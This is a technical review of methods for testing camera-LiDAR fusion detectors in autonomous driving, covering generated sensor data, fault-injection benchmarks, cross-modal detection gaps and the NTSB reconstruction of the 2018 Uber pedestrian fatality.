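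LiDAR scores have similar problems. Genesis's best Chamfer distance, 0.611, comes from giving the LiDAR branch real camera images, and it was 0.634 with generated images, as in joint generation. Guo and colleagues compare Genesis with HERMES, which scored 0.78 after one second and 1.17 after three, while Genesis hardly got worse over that time. But HERMES forecasts future scans, probably without being given the other vehicles' future positions, whereas Genesis receives their bounding boxes.

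Zhao and colleagues report a Chamfer distance of 0.154 for compressing and restoring real scans, not for generating new ones. Even scores for the same LiDAR generator on the same dataset can differ between papers. Xie and colleagues list RangeLDM's maximum mean discrepancy on nuScenes as 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, while Tang and colleagues list it as 2.75 × 10⁻⁴.

Of these five groups, only Xie and colleagues report a score that directly compares generated images with generated LiDAR data. A tester can't tell from the published figures which of the video models would give a fusion detector the most consistent input.

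### Specifying a rare vehicle

In most layouts, a truck carrying large trees is only a long box labelled "truck". M4World also lets the user specify the truck's appearance. Each object has a 3D box, a class, a reference picture and a written description, which the model combines into one token for each frame. The user can use the picture and text to specify that branches cover the back of the truck, while the box still controls the truck's position.

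Cheng and colleagues trained M4World on about 40,000 ten-second clips from vehicles with ten cameras and a front-facing LiDAR. The model generates the LiDAR range image as one more view, and some of its attention layers link overlapping views.

The researchers also noticed a problem with exaggerating the effect of the user's conditions at each denoising step, as LiFi does. Too much exaggeration makes the colours in a photograph too strong, but in a range image, where the values are distances, it moves surfaces closer or further away. Cheng and colleagues use a modified method for LiDAR to avoid this. LiFi uses the ordinary formula, so a tester should check its scans for such shifts.

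To measure consistency between cameras, Cheng and colleagues cropped the same object from several views at the same moment and asked a vision-language model whether the crops showed one object. The answer was yes for 78.9% of the sets from MagicDriveV2, 84.5% of those from M4World and 93.3% of those from real video, so M4World closed about two fifths of the gap between MagicDriveV2 and real video. This comparison is between two different models on the researchers' own data. The test does not include LiDAR, so a car whose LiDAR points were 5 metres out of place would not affect the score. Cheng and colleagues show generated LiDAR scans in example pictures but give no scores for them.

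M4World can't reliably generate an object that almost never appears in its training data, even with a picture and a description. For each such object, the researchers train a small add-on to the model. Half the clips used for this training show the rare object, and half show ordinary driving so that the model can still generate ordinary scenes. They tried this with trucks carrying trees, which appeared in fewer than five clips among hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings.

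They then generated 500 clips of these trucks and added them to 50,000 real clips used to train a detector. On a test set with 99 labelled boxes around such trucks, recall rose from 1.0% to 69.7%. The mAP for ordinary objects barely changed, from 66.7% to 66.8%.

The gain is large, but the 99 boxes probably show only a handful of trucks because there are so few recordings. Cheng and colleagues don't say whether the test clips were separate from those used to adapt the generator. They also don't compare their method with repeating the few real clips during training.

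Before the extra training, the detector missed 98 of 99 boxes in real recordings. Running the same detector on the 500 generated clips would have shown whether it missed the generated trucks about as often. That matters more to testers than the effect on training, which is all the researchers report.

Another version of M4World starts from a single edited picture. In one example, the researchers replaced a bus in a front-camera image with a cement mixer, and the model generated the other camera views and the following frames. A failing image from Zarei and colleagues could serve as the starting picture, but the tester would have to supply boxes for the objects in it, which means estimating their distances. The description of this version mentions only camera views, so it is unclear whether it can produce LiDAR data.

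Waymo announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. According to the company, the model generates both camera and LiDAR output, even for an elephant on the road, and users can control it with text prompts, scene layouts and driving actions. The announcement included no benchmark results, and it doesn't show how often the generated LiDAR points match the animal in the camera image or whether a real elephant would return similar points.

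### Searching for failures in the scene description

With a joint generator, a tester could search for failures by changing the scene description instead of the noise, which Zarei and colleagues changed. The program would generate camera and LiDAR data from a layout, run a fusion detector on both, and score its errors. It would then alter the most promising layouts, for example by moving a van, turning a cyclist or thickening the fog, and repeat the process. One possible score for a description d is

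S(d) = average over n of E(d, n) − λ U(d)

E(d, n) is the detector's error on the data generated from d with starting noise n. U(d) measures how implausible the layout is, for instance because two cars overlap, and λ is the weight given to U(d). We average over several noise samples so that the result doesn't depend on one badly drawn car. If the detector misses a van at 30 metres in nine of ten samples but a van at 35 metres in only two, 30 metres is the better candidate position.

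Changing the layout has several advantages over changing pixels. It affects both sensors, and the boxes also serve as labels. The tester can run camera-only and LiDAR-only detectors on the same scene to see which sensor caused the error. A result such as "misses a van half hidden by a lorry at 30 metres" is also specific enough to repeat on a test track with real vehicles, unlike a pattern of image noise.

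The computing time looks manageable. M4World's fastest version for 800 by 424 pixel images generates 2.3 frames a second for six cameras and a LiDAR on eight A100 graphics processors. A ten-second clip has 100 frames, so it takes about 43 seconds to generate. A search over 1,000 layouts would take about 12 hours with one noise sample per layout, or five days with ten.

False failures are a bigger problem. Suppose the layouts contain 1,000 pedestrians, the generator leaves out 50 of them, and the detector misses 2% of the other 950. The program would count 69 missed pedestrians, but 50 of them, or 72%, were never generated. A search for more misses would tend to increase that share, because it also rewards the generator's mistakes.

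An omission rate of this size is plausible. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, a vision-language model recognised the requested type of object in 90.6% of crops from M4World and 95.4% of crops from real video. Badly drawn objects, as well as missing ones, could contribute to the difference.

A tester would therefore have to confirm that each missed object appears in both outputs, perhaps by looking at the image and counting the LiDAR points inside the box. Checking automatically with another detector would be faster, but it could throw out real failures, as the final checks in CriticalScenes probably did. The LiDAR point count can also be hard to interpret, because a dark or distant pedestrian may return very few points even on a real road.

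MultiTest, by Gao and colleagues, comes closest to this kind of search. It tests fusion detectors, but it changes only the inserted cars and leaves the street and the weather as recorded. Challenger produces only camera video. X-Drive, Genesis, OmniGen and UniDriveDreamer use fusion detectors to judge their generated data or to measure its value for training, but none reports a search for scenes on which those detectors fail.

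### Generators trained on uneventful driving

A search can target scenes that are rare or absent in the generator's training data. In *HelloWorld*'s collection of driving clips, 82.8% were tagged as straight road, 84.1% were tagged as medium speed, and only 3.7% showed rain. In about 0.5% of the candidate training segments, the vehicle braked or accelerated at 3 m/s² or more, a threshold well below the braking rate of a full emergency stop.

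The developers kept every clip with a rare tag and discarded many of the common ones. This raised the share of clips with rain to 13.9% and the share with sharp turns from 4.9% to 18.4%. Selecting clips this way can make rare events more frequent in training, but it can't add events that the vehicles never recorded.

Collisions are likely to be among the rarest of these, since nearly all recorded drives end safely. If a search moves one box into the path of another, the generator may have no good example of what follows. It might merge the cars together, deform one of them, or keep the car in its lane despite the box's new position, as MObI sometimes does. The last error is particularly misleading because the scene would look normal but not match its label.

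A tester can reduce this risk by ending each scene before contact. A perception test loses little by this, because the system has to detect the other car while there is still time to brake. A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs about 33 metres to stop, so the most important frames show the other car at least that far away. The tester can compare the generated car in those frames with real recordings of cars at the same distance and angle, even if no vehicle has recorded the crash.

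## Fault-injection tests of camera-LiDAR fusion

Fault injection starts from a real recording and damages it in a defined way, for example by blacking out a camera or deleting the data from some of the laser beams. Researchers call this damage a corruption. The objects and their labels stay as recorded, so a tester can run the same scene with and without the corruption and compare the results. This makes a missed car easier to interpret than in a generated scene, where the generator may have drawn the car badly or left it out.

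### Four conditions

The basic test runs each scene four times: with both sensors clean, with only the camera degraded, with only the LiDAR degraded, and with both degraded. Running single-sensor detectors on the same data helps show what each sensor could have contributed alone. The invented results below give the number of pedestrians found out of 100.

| Detector | Both clean | Camera degraded | LiDAR degraded | Both degraded |
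|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| LiDAR only | 85 | 85 | 50 | 50 |
| Fusion A | 95 | 86 | 82 | 55 |
| Fusion B | 95 | 60 | 82 | 47 |

The camera-only detector finds half as many pedestrians when its images are degraded, which is a camera weakness. Fusion A still finds 86, about as many as LiDAR alone, so the second sensor makes up for most of the damage. Fusion B finds only 60, while the LiDAR-only detector finds 85 from the same undamaged LiDAR data, so Fusion B would do better if it ignored the camera. A test with images alone can't reveal this fusion weakness. F-PointNet could easily behave like Fusion B, because it searches the point cloud only where an image detector has drawn a box.

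The last column shows how far each sensor was covering for the other. If S is the number of pedestrians found, the extra loss from having both faults at once is

Extra loss = S_camera + S_LiDAR − S_clean − S_both

Here S_camera and S_LiDAR are the results with only the camera or only the LiDAR degraded. For Fusion A, the extra loss is 86 + 82 − 95 − 55 = 18. It misses 9 more pedestrians with the camera fault alone and 13 more with the LiDAR fault alone, but 40 more with both, because each sensor had been detecting pedestrians that the other missed. For Fusion B, the extra loss is zero. Fusion A still does at least as well as Fusion B in every condition, so a large extra loss is not in itself a bad sign.

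### The corruptions in MSC-Bench

*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied 16 types of corruption to the nuScenes validation recordings. Ten are listed below. The other six each combine a camera fault (camera crash or frame lost) with one of the three LiDAR faults, so this part of the benchmark follows the four-condition design.

| Corruption | Sensors affected | Mildest level | Most severe level |
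|---|---|---|---|
| Camera crash | Camera | 2 of 6 cameras lost | 5 of 6 cameras lost |
| Frame lost | Camera | 2 in 6 frames lost | 5 in 6 frames lost |
| Cross sensor | LiDAR | 8 of 32 beams removed | 20 of 32 beams removed |
| Crosstalk (interference from other LiDARs) | LiDAR | 3% | 12% |
| Incomplete echo | LiDAR | 75% drop ratio | 95% drop ratio |
| Temporal misalignment | Both | 20% chance of a frozen frame | 60% chance |
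| Spatial misalignment | Both | 1 degree, 20% chance | 3 degrees, 60% chance |
| Motion blur | Both | Jitter of 0.06 | Jitter of 0.13 |
| Fog | Both | 300 m visibility | 50 m visibility |
| Snow | Both | 5 mm/h | 70 mm/h |

The researchers tested six fusion detectors and four systems that draw road maps from sensor data. For each corruption, they averaged a system's scores over three severity levels and divided the average by the system's score on clean data. The table gives the nuScenes detection score (NDS). The middle column is calculated from the other two.

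| Detector | Clean NDS | Average NDS with corruption | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is-Fusion | 74.0 | 46.0 | 62.1% |
| SparseFusion | 73.2 | 44.0 | 60.1% |
| CMT | 72.9 | 49.0 | 67.2% |
| BEVFusion | 71.4 | 39.2 | 54.9% |
| TransFusion | 70.8 | 42.6 | 60.1% |
| DeepInteraction | 69.1 | 40.8 | 59.0% |

A high clean score was a poor guide to robustness. Is-Fusion did best on clean data, but CMT retained the most with corruption.

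The largest losses in object detection came from removing LiDAR beams, alone or together with a camera fault. Losing cameras, camera frames or LiDAR echoes each had little effect on its own. When a camera fault and incomplete echoes occurred together, scores fell substantially, much as they did for Fusion A. Frozen frames and fog did little harm at the two milder levels but a lot at the most severe one. Snow was the worst corruption for the mapping systems, cutting their mAP from 62.5–74.3 on clean data to 19–24.

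Liu and colleagues included the beam corruption because vehicles carry different LiDAR models, so the result reflects a change of equipment more than a fault during a drive. A manufacturer that switched to a 12-beam LiDAR would presumably retrain the detector.

The misalignment levels are also hard to interpret because they change both the angle and the share of the data affected. Suppose a 1-degree rotation halved a detector's score on every affected frame. At the mildest level, only about a fifth of the frames are affected, so the overall score would fall by roughly 10% and the detector would look robust.

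### Why camera faults cost less

*Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour et al., 2025) presents ReliFusion, a detector that estimates how reliable each sensor's data is. During training, it learns to distinguish matching pairs of camera and LiDAR features from corrupted ones. It then multiplies each sensor's contribution by a confidence score between 0 and 1. The table compares its mAP with that of BEVFusion. Two research teams gave their models that name, and this one is not the model used in the other tests described here.

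| Fault | BEVFusion | ReliFusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 70.6 |
| Front camera lost | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| All cameras lost except the front one | 65.1 | 65.9 |
| Half of each object's pixels hidden | 65.9 | 67.8 |
| Half of the LiDAR points on objects removed | 50.3 | 53.1 |
| LiDAR covers only 180 degrees | 46.4 | 52.4 |
| LiDAR covers only 120 degrees | 41.5 | 44.9 |
| No LiDAR | 12.4 | 24.6 |

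The camera faults lowered ReliFusion's score by 2.3 to 4.7 points, while the LiDAR faults lowered it by 17.5 to 46. Sadeghian and colleagues attribute this difference to fusion methods relying mainly on LiDAR. However, the camera and LiDAR faults are not matched in size. If a car covers 7,500 pixels and returns 50 LiDAR points, losing half of each leaves 3,750 pixels but only 25 LiDAR points. ReliFusion's fault-free score is also identical to its score on the separate nuScenes test set, whereas the two scores differ for each of its rivals. ReliFusion's scores with and without faults may therefore come from different recordings, which would make the measured drops slightly inaccurate.

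Neither problem is large enough to overturn the result. Losing five of six cameras is a bigger fault than losing half of the LiDAR's field of view, yet it reduced performance only a quarter as much. Other tests gave similar results. In *SB-BEVFUSION*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) removed one sensor completely and measured mAP on nuScenes.

| Detector | Both sensors | No camera | No LiDAR |
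|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |

BEVFormer, a camera-only detector, scores about 42 on the same dataset, so BEVFusion's collapse without LiDAR comes from a weakness in its fusion rather than a lack of information in the images. The reliance on LiDAR also depends on training. Essl and colleagues trained SB-BEVFusion on a mix of samples with both sensors, only LiDAR, or only cameras, and it kept more of its score whichever sensor was missing.

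The scoring also favours LiDAR, because nuScenes matches detections to objects by distance. The ten scored classes include cars, pedestrians and traffic cones but not traffic lights, whose colour only a camera can record. A camera fault that hardly changes mAP could therefore still make a vehicle run a red light.

### When a bad image is worse than none

Tests by Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, suggest that a failing image may endanger a vehicle even when its LiDAR works. They applied severe faults to one sensor at a time and left the other clean. The table gives mAP for four of their test conditions. In the last one, only 4 or 8 of the LiDAR's 32 beams remain (the paper's descriptions differ). PFS is their addition to existing detectors.

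| Detector | Clean | Very dark images | All six cameras lost | Most LiDAR beams removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoME | 72.1 | 44.6 | 63.8 | 23.1 |
| SparseFusion | 70.5 | 55.9 | 55.4 | 5.2 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 55.4 | 62.0 | 32.6 |
| BEVFusion | 69.2 | 58.8 | 62.6 | 12.1 |
| DeepInteraction | 68.9 | 58.8 | 53.7 | 7.7 |
| UniBEV | 65.3 | 55.4 | 56.7 | 25.6 |
| BEVFusion with PFS | 69.5 | 63.2 | 63.8 | 17.5 |
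| UniBEV with PFS | 65.3 | 58.9 | 58.4 | 33.8 |

Four of the six unmodified detectors did worse with dark images than with no images. MoME did 19 points worse, even though its designers built it to cope with sensor failures. A blank image is easy to recognise as useless, but a dark and noisy one still produces features that the detector may rely on. Testers who have a failing image can therefore usefully add a fifth condition, in which the cameras are blanked out. If the fusion detector finds the car without the image but misses it with the image, the image is causing an error that the LiDAR data can't correct.

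PFS works on the fused features, before the final detection step. It corrects shifts in their overall statistics, estimates how reliable they are at each ground location, and adds a learned correction where reliability is low. With PFS, BEVFusion scored nearly as well with dark images as it did without cameras. Dong and colleagues trained PFS on the same eight fault types they used in this test, so these gains may not extend to other faults.

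Two further tests suggest that some of them do. On nuScenes-C, a set of corrupted nuScenes recordings, PFS raised BEVFusion's mAP from 54.1 to 67.9 in simulated fog and from 62.8 to 65.5 in simulated snow. The researchers also recorded 200 real frames with one camera and a 32-beam LiDAR. On these frames, PFS raised BEVFusion's mAP from 32.9 to 35.3 by day and from 24.1 to 29.2 at night. The larger gain at night fits the simulated results, although the day and night frames show different scenes.

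### Is snow a fault in both sensors?

*MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) also tests its detector on nuScenes-C. The detector estimates how reliable each sensor is at every place on the ground, using clues such as LiDAR point density, and weights the features accordingly. Its average mAP fell from 74.9 on clean data to 68.5 on corrupted data, while that of RoboFusion, an earlier detector, fell from 69.9 to 63.9. RoboFusion did better in snow, scoring 67.1 to MambaFusion's 65.2. Narayanan and colleagues attribute this to snow degrading both sensors at once, which leaves the detector without good data from either.

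The single-sensor detectors in the same test don't support this explanation well. CenterPoint uses only LiDAR, and BEVFormer only cameras.

| Condition | CenterPoint (LiDAR) | BEVFormer (camera) | BEVFusion | RoboFusion | MambaFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59.3 | 41.7 | 68.5 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| Snow | 55.9 | 5.7 | 62.8 | 67.1 | 65.2 |
| Fog | 43.8 | 32.8 | 54.1 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| Strong sunlight | 54.2 | 41.7 | 64.4 | 67.2 | 68.0 |

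In this benchmark, snow is mostly a camera fault, since it lowered the score of the LiDAR-based CenterPoint by 6% and that of the camera-based BEVFormer by 86%. Fog is closer to a fault in both sensors, since it lowered CenterPoint's score by 26% and BEVFormer's by 21%, yet MambaFusion nearly matched RoboFusion in fog.

Another MambaFusion result is consistent with a camera fault. With the cameras switched off and the LiDAR clean, it retained 85.2% of its mAP, or about 63.8. Its score in snow was only slightly higher, at 65.2, so it may have gained almost nothing from the snowy images while its LiDAR data stayed largely usable. However, MambaFusion's LiDAR branch could be more sensitive to snow than CenterPoint, which is a different network. Running that branch alone on the snowy scans would show whether it is.

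### When the camera makes up for LiDAR

Cameras compensate best where LiDAR already contributes little. In a small part of nuScenes, *DepthFusion* (Ji, Yang and Zhang, 2025) found an average of 164 LiDAR points per object within 10 metres and fewer than one between 30 and 50 metres. Its detector therefore weights image features according to distance.

DepthFusion tests its detector by deleting all LiDAR points beyond 40 metres. For objects that far away, its mAP fell from 33.6 to 31.2, while BEVFusion's fell from 20.4 to 16.9. A LiDAR-only detector scored 15.4 with its distant points intact. The camera was thus providing most of the information at this range before the points were deleted, so the test is weak evidence of how the detectors would handle losing LiDAR points on a car 15 metres away.

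Across nuScenes-C, DepthFusion's average mAP fell 6.7 points, from 69.8 to 63.1, while BEVFusion's fell 7.4 points. The averages for each corruption category differ much more.

| Category | DepthFusion's mAP |
|---|---|
| Clean | 69.8 |
| Weather | 67.5 |
| Damage to individual objects | 67.1 |
| Sensor noise and lost data | 62.9 |
| Misalignment | 62.4 |
| Motion | 47.5 |

The motion category probably scores so low because of errors in correcting LiDAR points for the vehicle's own movement. Narayanan and colleagues list this corruption separately. It cut BEVFusion's mAP to 27.6 and MambaFusion's to 51.0, so intact images are of limited help when the LiDAR points are all present but in the wrong places. Motion blur in the images lowered MambaFusion's mAP by only about one point.

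### Missing data and misleading data

The same difference appears in Essl and colleagues' results on MultiCorrupt, another set of corrupted nuScenes recordings. When a sensor is missing, SB-BEVFusion skips the fusion step and uses the other sensor's features. When both sensors deliver data, it averages their features, even if one set is corrupted. The table gives NDS at the lowest and highest of three severity levels.

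| Corruption | BEVFusion, mild | BEVFusion, severe | SB-BEVFusion, mild | SB-BEVFusion, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 70.3 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| LiDAR beams removed | 63.4 | 30.5 | 62.2 | 31.9 |
| Fog | 64.8 | 34.5 | 64.6 | 35.7 |
| Motion blur | 66.9 | 49.9 | 66.3 | 52.0 |
| Spatial misalignment | 58.4 | 42.4 | 59.2 | 44.1 |
| Temporal misalignment | 62.8 | 46.8 | 62.5 | 47.1 |

Averaged over all three levels, SB-BEVFusion had an NDS of 53.2 and BEVFusion 52.7, so the training that raised mAP by 19 points when the LiDAR was missing raised NDS by only half a point when the data was corrupted. Essl and colleagues report that SB-BEVFusion retained 76.8% of its clean score, slightly more than UniBEV's 76.6%. However, their published scores give 76.3% for SB-BEVFusion, which would put UniBEV ahead.

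The fog results are labeled "camera fog", but it is unclear whether the LiDAR scans were foggy too. SB-BEVFusion has an NDS of 69.6 without any camera, so if only the images were foggy, they halved the score of a detector that hardly needs them. If the scans were foggy as well, much of the loss could come from the LiDAR.

Misalignment doesn't fit the four conditions, since each sensor's data may be perfect on its own. Narayanan and colleagues rotated and shifted the cameras while keeping the LiDAR fixed. An error of 1 degree and 10 centimetres lowered the NDS of a simpler version of their detector from 73.2 to 67.9. With an added module that learns to realign the camera and LiDAR features, the NDS fell from 74.8 to 71.6. Rotating the LiDAR instead would also move the detected boxes away from their labels, so testers should report which sensor they moved.

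### From detection scores to driving

Detection scores don't show what the vehicle would do. Suppose the car from the earlier example, which needs about 33 metres to stop from 20 m/s, is approaching a stopped vehicle. If a fault reduces the detection distance from 60 to 45 metres, the car still has room to stop, but if a fault reduces it from 45 to 30 metres, the car crashes at about 6 m/s, even before allowing for reaction time. Both reductions are 15 metres and could have a similar effect on mAP.

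*FADE* (2025) addresses this by testing how sensor faults change the behaviour of the whole driving system. The four-condition design also works in a closed-loop simulator, where a tester can drive the same route under each condition and compare collisions, the distance at which braking starts, and unnecessary stops.

Baresi and colleagues edited only the images when they tested InterFuser, so their test resembles the camera-only condition. If the edits kept the traffic lights red, InterFuser's many red-light violations and few collisions would be expected if its LiDAR helps with obstacles but not with signals.

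### Limits of standard corruptions

Standard corruptions are easy to repeat. Dong and colleagues, for instance, fix the random numbers for each sample so that every detector receives exactly the same damaged data. But these benchmarks use settings chosen in advance, and none searches for the combination of scene and fault that causes the worst failure. MultiTest's guided search found more missed cars than random insertion did, so a search over faults could well reveal more than a fixed list. It could vary which camera fails, when the fault begins and how long it lasts. Because the recording is real, the failures it found could not come from details a generator left out, though some might come from faults that make an object undetectable to any system.

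An average over corruptions also gives each type the same weight, however often it occurs on the road. A detector could improve its average by handling crosstalk better while getting worse in fog.

The combinations may not match physical conditions either. When training PFS, Dong and colleagues corrupted the camera and LiDAR data independently, each with a probability of 30%, so both were corrupted in only 9% of the samples. Independent corruption makes sense for unrelated hardware faults, but fog affects both sensors at once. MSC-Bench partly solves this by matching the fog in the images to the fog in the LiDAR data.

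A simulated corruption can mainly harm a different sensor than the real condition would. The strong-sunlight corruption in nuScenes-C left the score of the camera-only BEVFormer unchanged but lowered that of the LiDAR-only CenterPoint by 5 points. On a real road, a low sun shining into the lens would probably harm the camera more. A fusion detector's good result on this test is therefore weak evidence that it can handle glare.

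## What recorded driving and crash investigations show

Recordings of real drives can show how often a camera and a LiDAR miss the same object in ordinary driving, which fault-injection tests can't show because they use damage chosen in advance. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector on the same recordings and compared the results object by object.

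### Which detector finds which objects

The camera detector was StreamPETR and the LiDAR detector was TransFusion-L. For every object that human annotators had labelled, the researchers checked whether either detector had drawn a matching box. A match required a bird's-eye-view IoU above 0.3, and they ignored boxes with confidence below 0.3. They checked about 0.4 million objects, of which 187,544 came from nuScenes, about 191,000 from Waymo's dataset and about 19,000 from KITTI. The table gives the results for nuScenes.

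| Objects | Found by both | Camera only | LiDAR only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% |
| Trucks | 46.5% | 2.9% | 24.2% | 26.4% |
| Cars | 52.1% | 5.3% | 19.6% | 23.0% |
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% |
| Bicycles | 21.3% | 14.2% | 18.5% | 46.0% |
| Traffic cones | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% |

Of the traffic cones, 16.8% were found only by the camera detector, compared with 2.9% of the trucks. Few laser beams hit a cone, but its shape and colour can still stand out in an image. Cao and colleagues conclude that an object's size matters regardless of its distance. But their figures for each class combine all distances, so cones may differ from trucks partly because they were labelled at different distances. Distance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the camera-only rate for all objects is at most 11.3% in any distance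 band.

That maximum occurs between 10 and 30 metres, where LiDAR points are already sparse but images still show small objects clearly. It is only slightly higher than the 10.4% rate within 10 metres. LiDAR has the advantage in every distance band. Between 10 and 30 metres, the LiDAR detector alone found 22.8% of objects, twice as many as the camera detector alone.

LiDAR's advantage over the camera also varied with direction. The LiDAR detector found 7 percentage points more objects than the camera detector in front of the vehicle, but 20 points more behind it. The researchers suggest that the wider lens of the nuScenes rear camera causes this difference. A tester who uses only front-facing images could therefore underestimate how much a vehicle relies on LiDAR.

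To find out which properties are associated with missed objects, Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict an object's group from its distance, direction, class, size, visibility and number of LiDAR points. They then estimated how much each property contributed to the predictions, comparing each object only with others in the same distance band. The number of points mattered most within 10 metres, and distance mattered most beyond 50. Distance and sparse LiDAR coverage together made an object harder to detect than the sum of their separate effects would suggest, which is a reason to vary both together in tests. The classifier was poor at recognising objects that only the camera would find, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.45.

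### How much depends on the detectors

These groups reflect the two detectors more than the two sensors. TransFusion-L may miss a pedestrian even when the LiDAR returns 40 points from that person. When Cao and colleagues replaced StreamPETR with weaker camera detectors, the share of pedestrians found only by the camera fell from 13.7% to 9.5% with BEVFormer and 6.4% with FCOS3D. For cars, it fell from 5.3% to 3.7% and 2.6%. The pedestrian rate remained about two and a half times the car rate, so the ranking of classes is more reliable than the percentages. Pedestrians also had the higher rate in KITTI and Waymo, but the findings about distance come from nuScenes alone.

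The matching rule affects small objects most. If a box for a cone 0.4 metres wide is 22 centimetres too far to one side, its IoU falls below 0.3. A box for a car 2 metres wide would have to be about 1.1 metres off. The researchers say that their labels isolate missed objects, but the detector may have found some of the "missed" cones and slightly misplaced them. The labels don't cover false detections.

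### Shared failures

Suppose a camera detector misses 20% of pedestrians and a LiDAR detector misses 10%. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of pedestrians. If 60% of the LiDAR misses coincide with camera misses, both detectors miss 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%. Out of 1,000 pedestrians, both would miss 60 instead of 20, although each detector's own miss rate is unchanged. The LiDAR detector would find 70% of the pedestrians that the camera detector misses, instead of 90%.

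The same calculation works for the nuScenes results. The figures below are calculated from the shares that Cao and colleagues published.

| Distance | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed | Camera misses that LiDAR finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 72% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 54% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 43% |
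| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 24% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 42% |

In every distance band, the two detectors miss the same objects more often than independent detectors would. Distance explains only a small part of the overall excess. If misses were independent within each band, the total would be about 24%, based on the object counts implied by the published averages, which is well below 31.2%. Much of the rest is probably due to objects that are hard for both detectors at any distance because they are small or mostly hidden behind a van.

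The last column gives a rough idea of how well a camera failure predicts a failure in a vehicle that also has LiDAR. Within 10 metres, the LiDAR detector found nearly three quarters of the objects that the camera detector missed, but beyond 50 metres it found only a quarter. These are ordinary misses, whereas a generated image with strong glare might make the camera detector miss an object that LiDAR can easily detect. A fusion detector may also combine two weak signals into one detection, or lose an object that one sensor detected clearly.

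### Using the results in fusion detectors

Cao and colleagues also turned their results into a map that a fusion detector can use. For each patch of ground around the vehicle, the map estimates what share of objects the camera and LiDAR detectors would find there, based on distance, direction and the current density of LiDAR points. An added layer gives the camera features the weight

w_C = g_C S_C^λ / (g_C S_C^λ + g_L S_L^λ)

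S_C and S_L are the two estimates from the map, and g_C and g_L are weights that the layer calculates from the current features. The detector learns λ, which controls the map's influence. If g_C and g_L are equal, with S_C at 0.4 and S_L at 0.8, the camera gets a third of the weight when λ is 1 and a fifth when λ is 2.

The researchers built the map from the nuScenes training recordings, added it to four existing detectors and tested them on separate recordings.

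| Detector | mAP before | mAP with the map | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 67.5 | 68.8 | 1.3 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 69.6 | 1.1 |
| FUTR3D | 67.3 | 67.7 | 0.4 |
| GAFusion | 72.1 | 72.2 | 0.1 |

GAFusion's gain was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute the differences in gain to how well each detector already adjusts the weight it gives each sensor. For BEVFusion, further training with the added layer but no map raised the score by 0.3 points, so the map contributed about 0.8. A map based only on distance and direction gave a gain of 0.2 points, no more than the training without a map. Most of the benefit therefore depends on measuring the density of LiDAR points during the drive. The gains show that the mined patterns contain useful information, but Cao and colleagues don't report whether the detectors recovered the objects that one or both sensors had missed.

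### The pedestrian who kept changing class

A vehicle that detects an object can still hit it if it mispredicts the object's path. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle had eleven cameras, eight radars and a LiDAR. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the vehicle's data to reconstruct a timeline of what the driving system had detected.

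| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (LiDAR) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (LiDAR) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (LiDAR) | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown (LiDAR) | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (LiDAR) | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (LiDAR) | Along the next lane |
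| 1.5 | Unknown object (LiDAR) | Stationary, partly in the vehicle's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (LiDAR) | In the vehicle's lane |

The radar first detected the pedestrian about 107 metres away, and the system tracked her until the crash. But whenever her classification changed, the system treated her as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s moves 5.6 metres sideways between 5.2 and 1.2 seconds before impact, and that movement would have revealed that she was crossing. The system also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

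The wrong prediction left the system too little time to brake. It could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. At about 20 m/s, it would have needed roughly 42 metres to stop within those limits, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that moment it had classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then, as designed, suppressed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms.

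No single-image test would have exposed this failure. The woman became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, although the NTSB found that the street was much brighter to human eyes than another forward-facing camera's video made it look. The timeline doesn't list a camera as the source of any classification. A test on an image from the last two seconds could show a detector labelling a person with a bicycle as a bicycle, which would look like a minor error. Counting consecutive missed frames wouldn't have exposed the failure either, because the system kept tracking her. A test would have to include the tracker and the path prediction, and compare the predicted path with the real one each time the classification changed.

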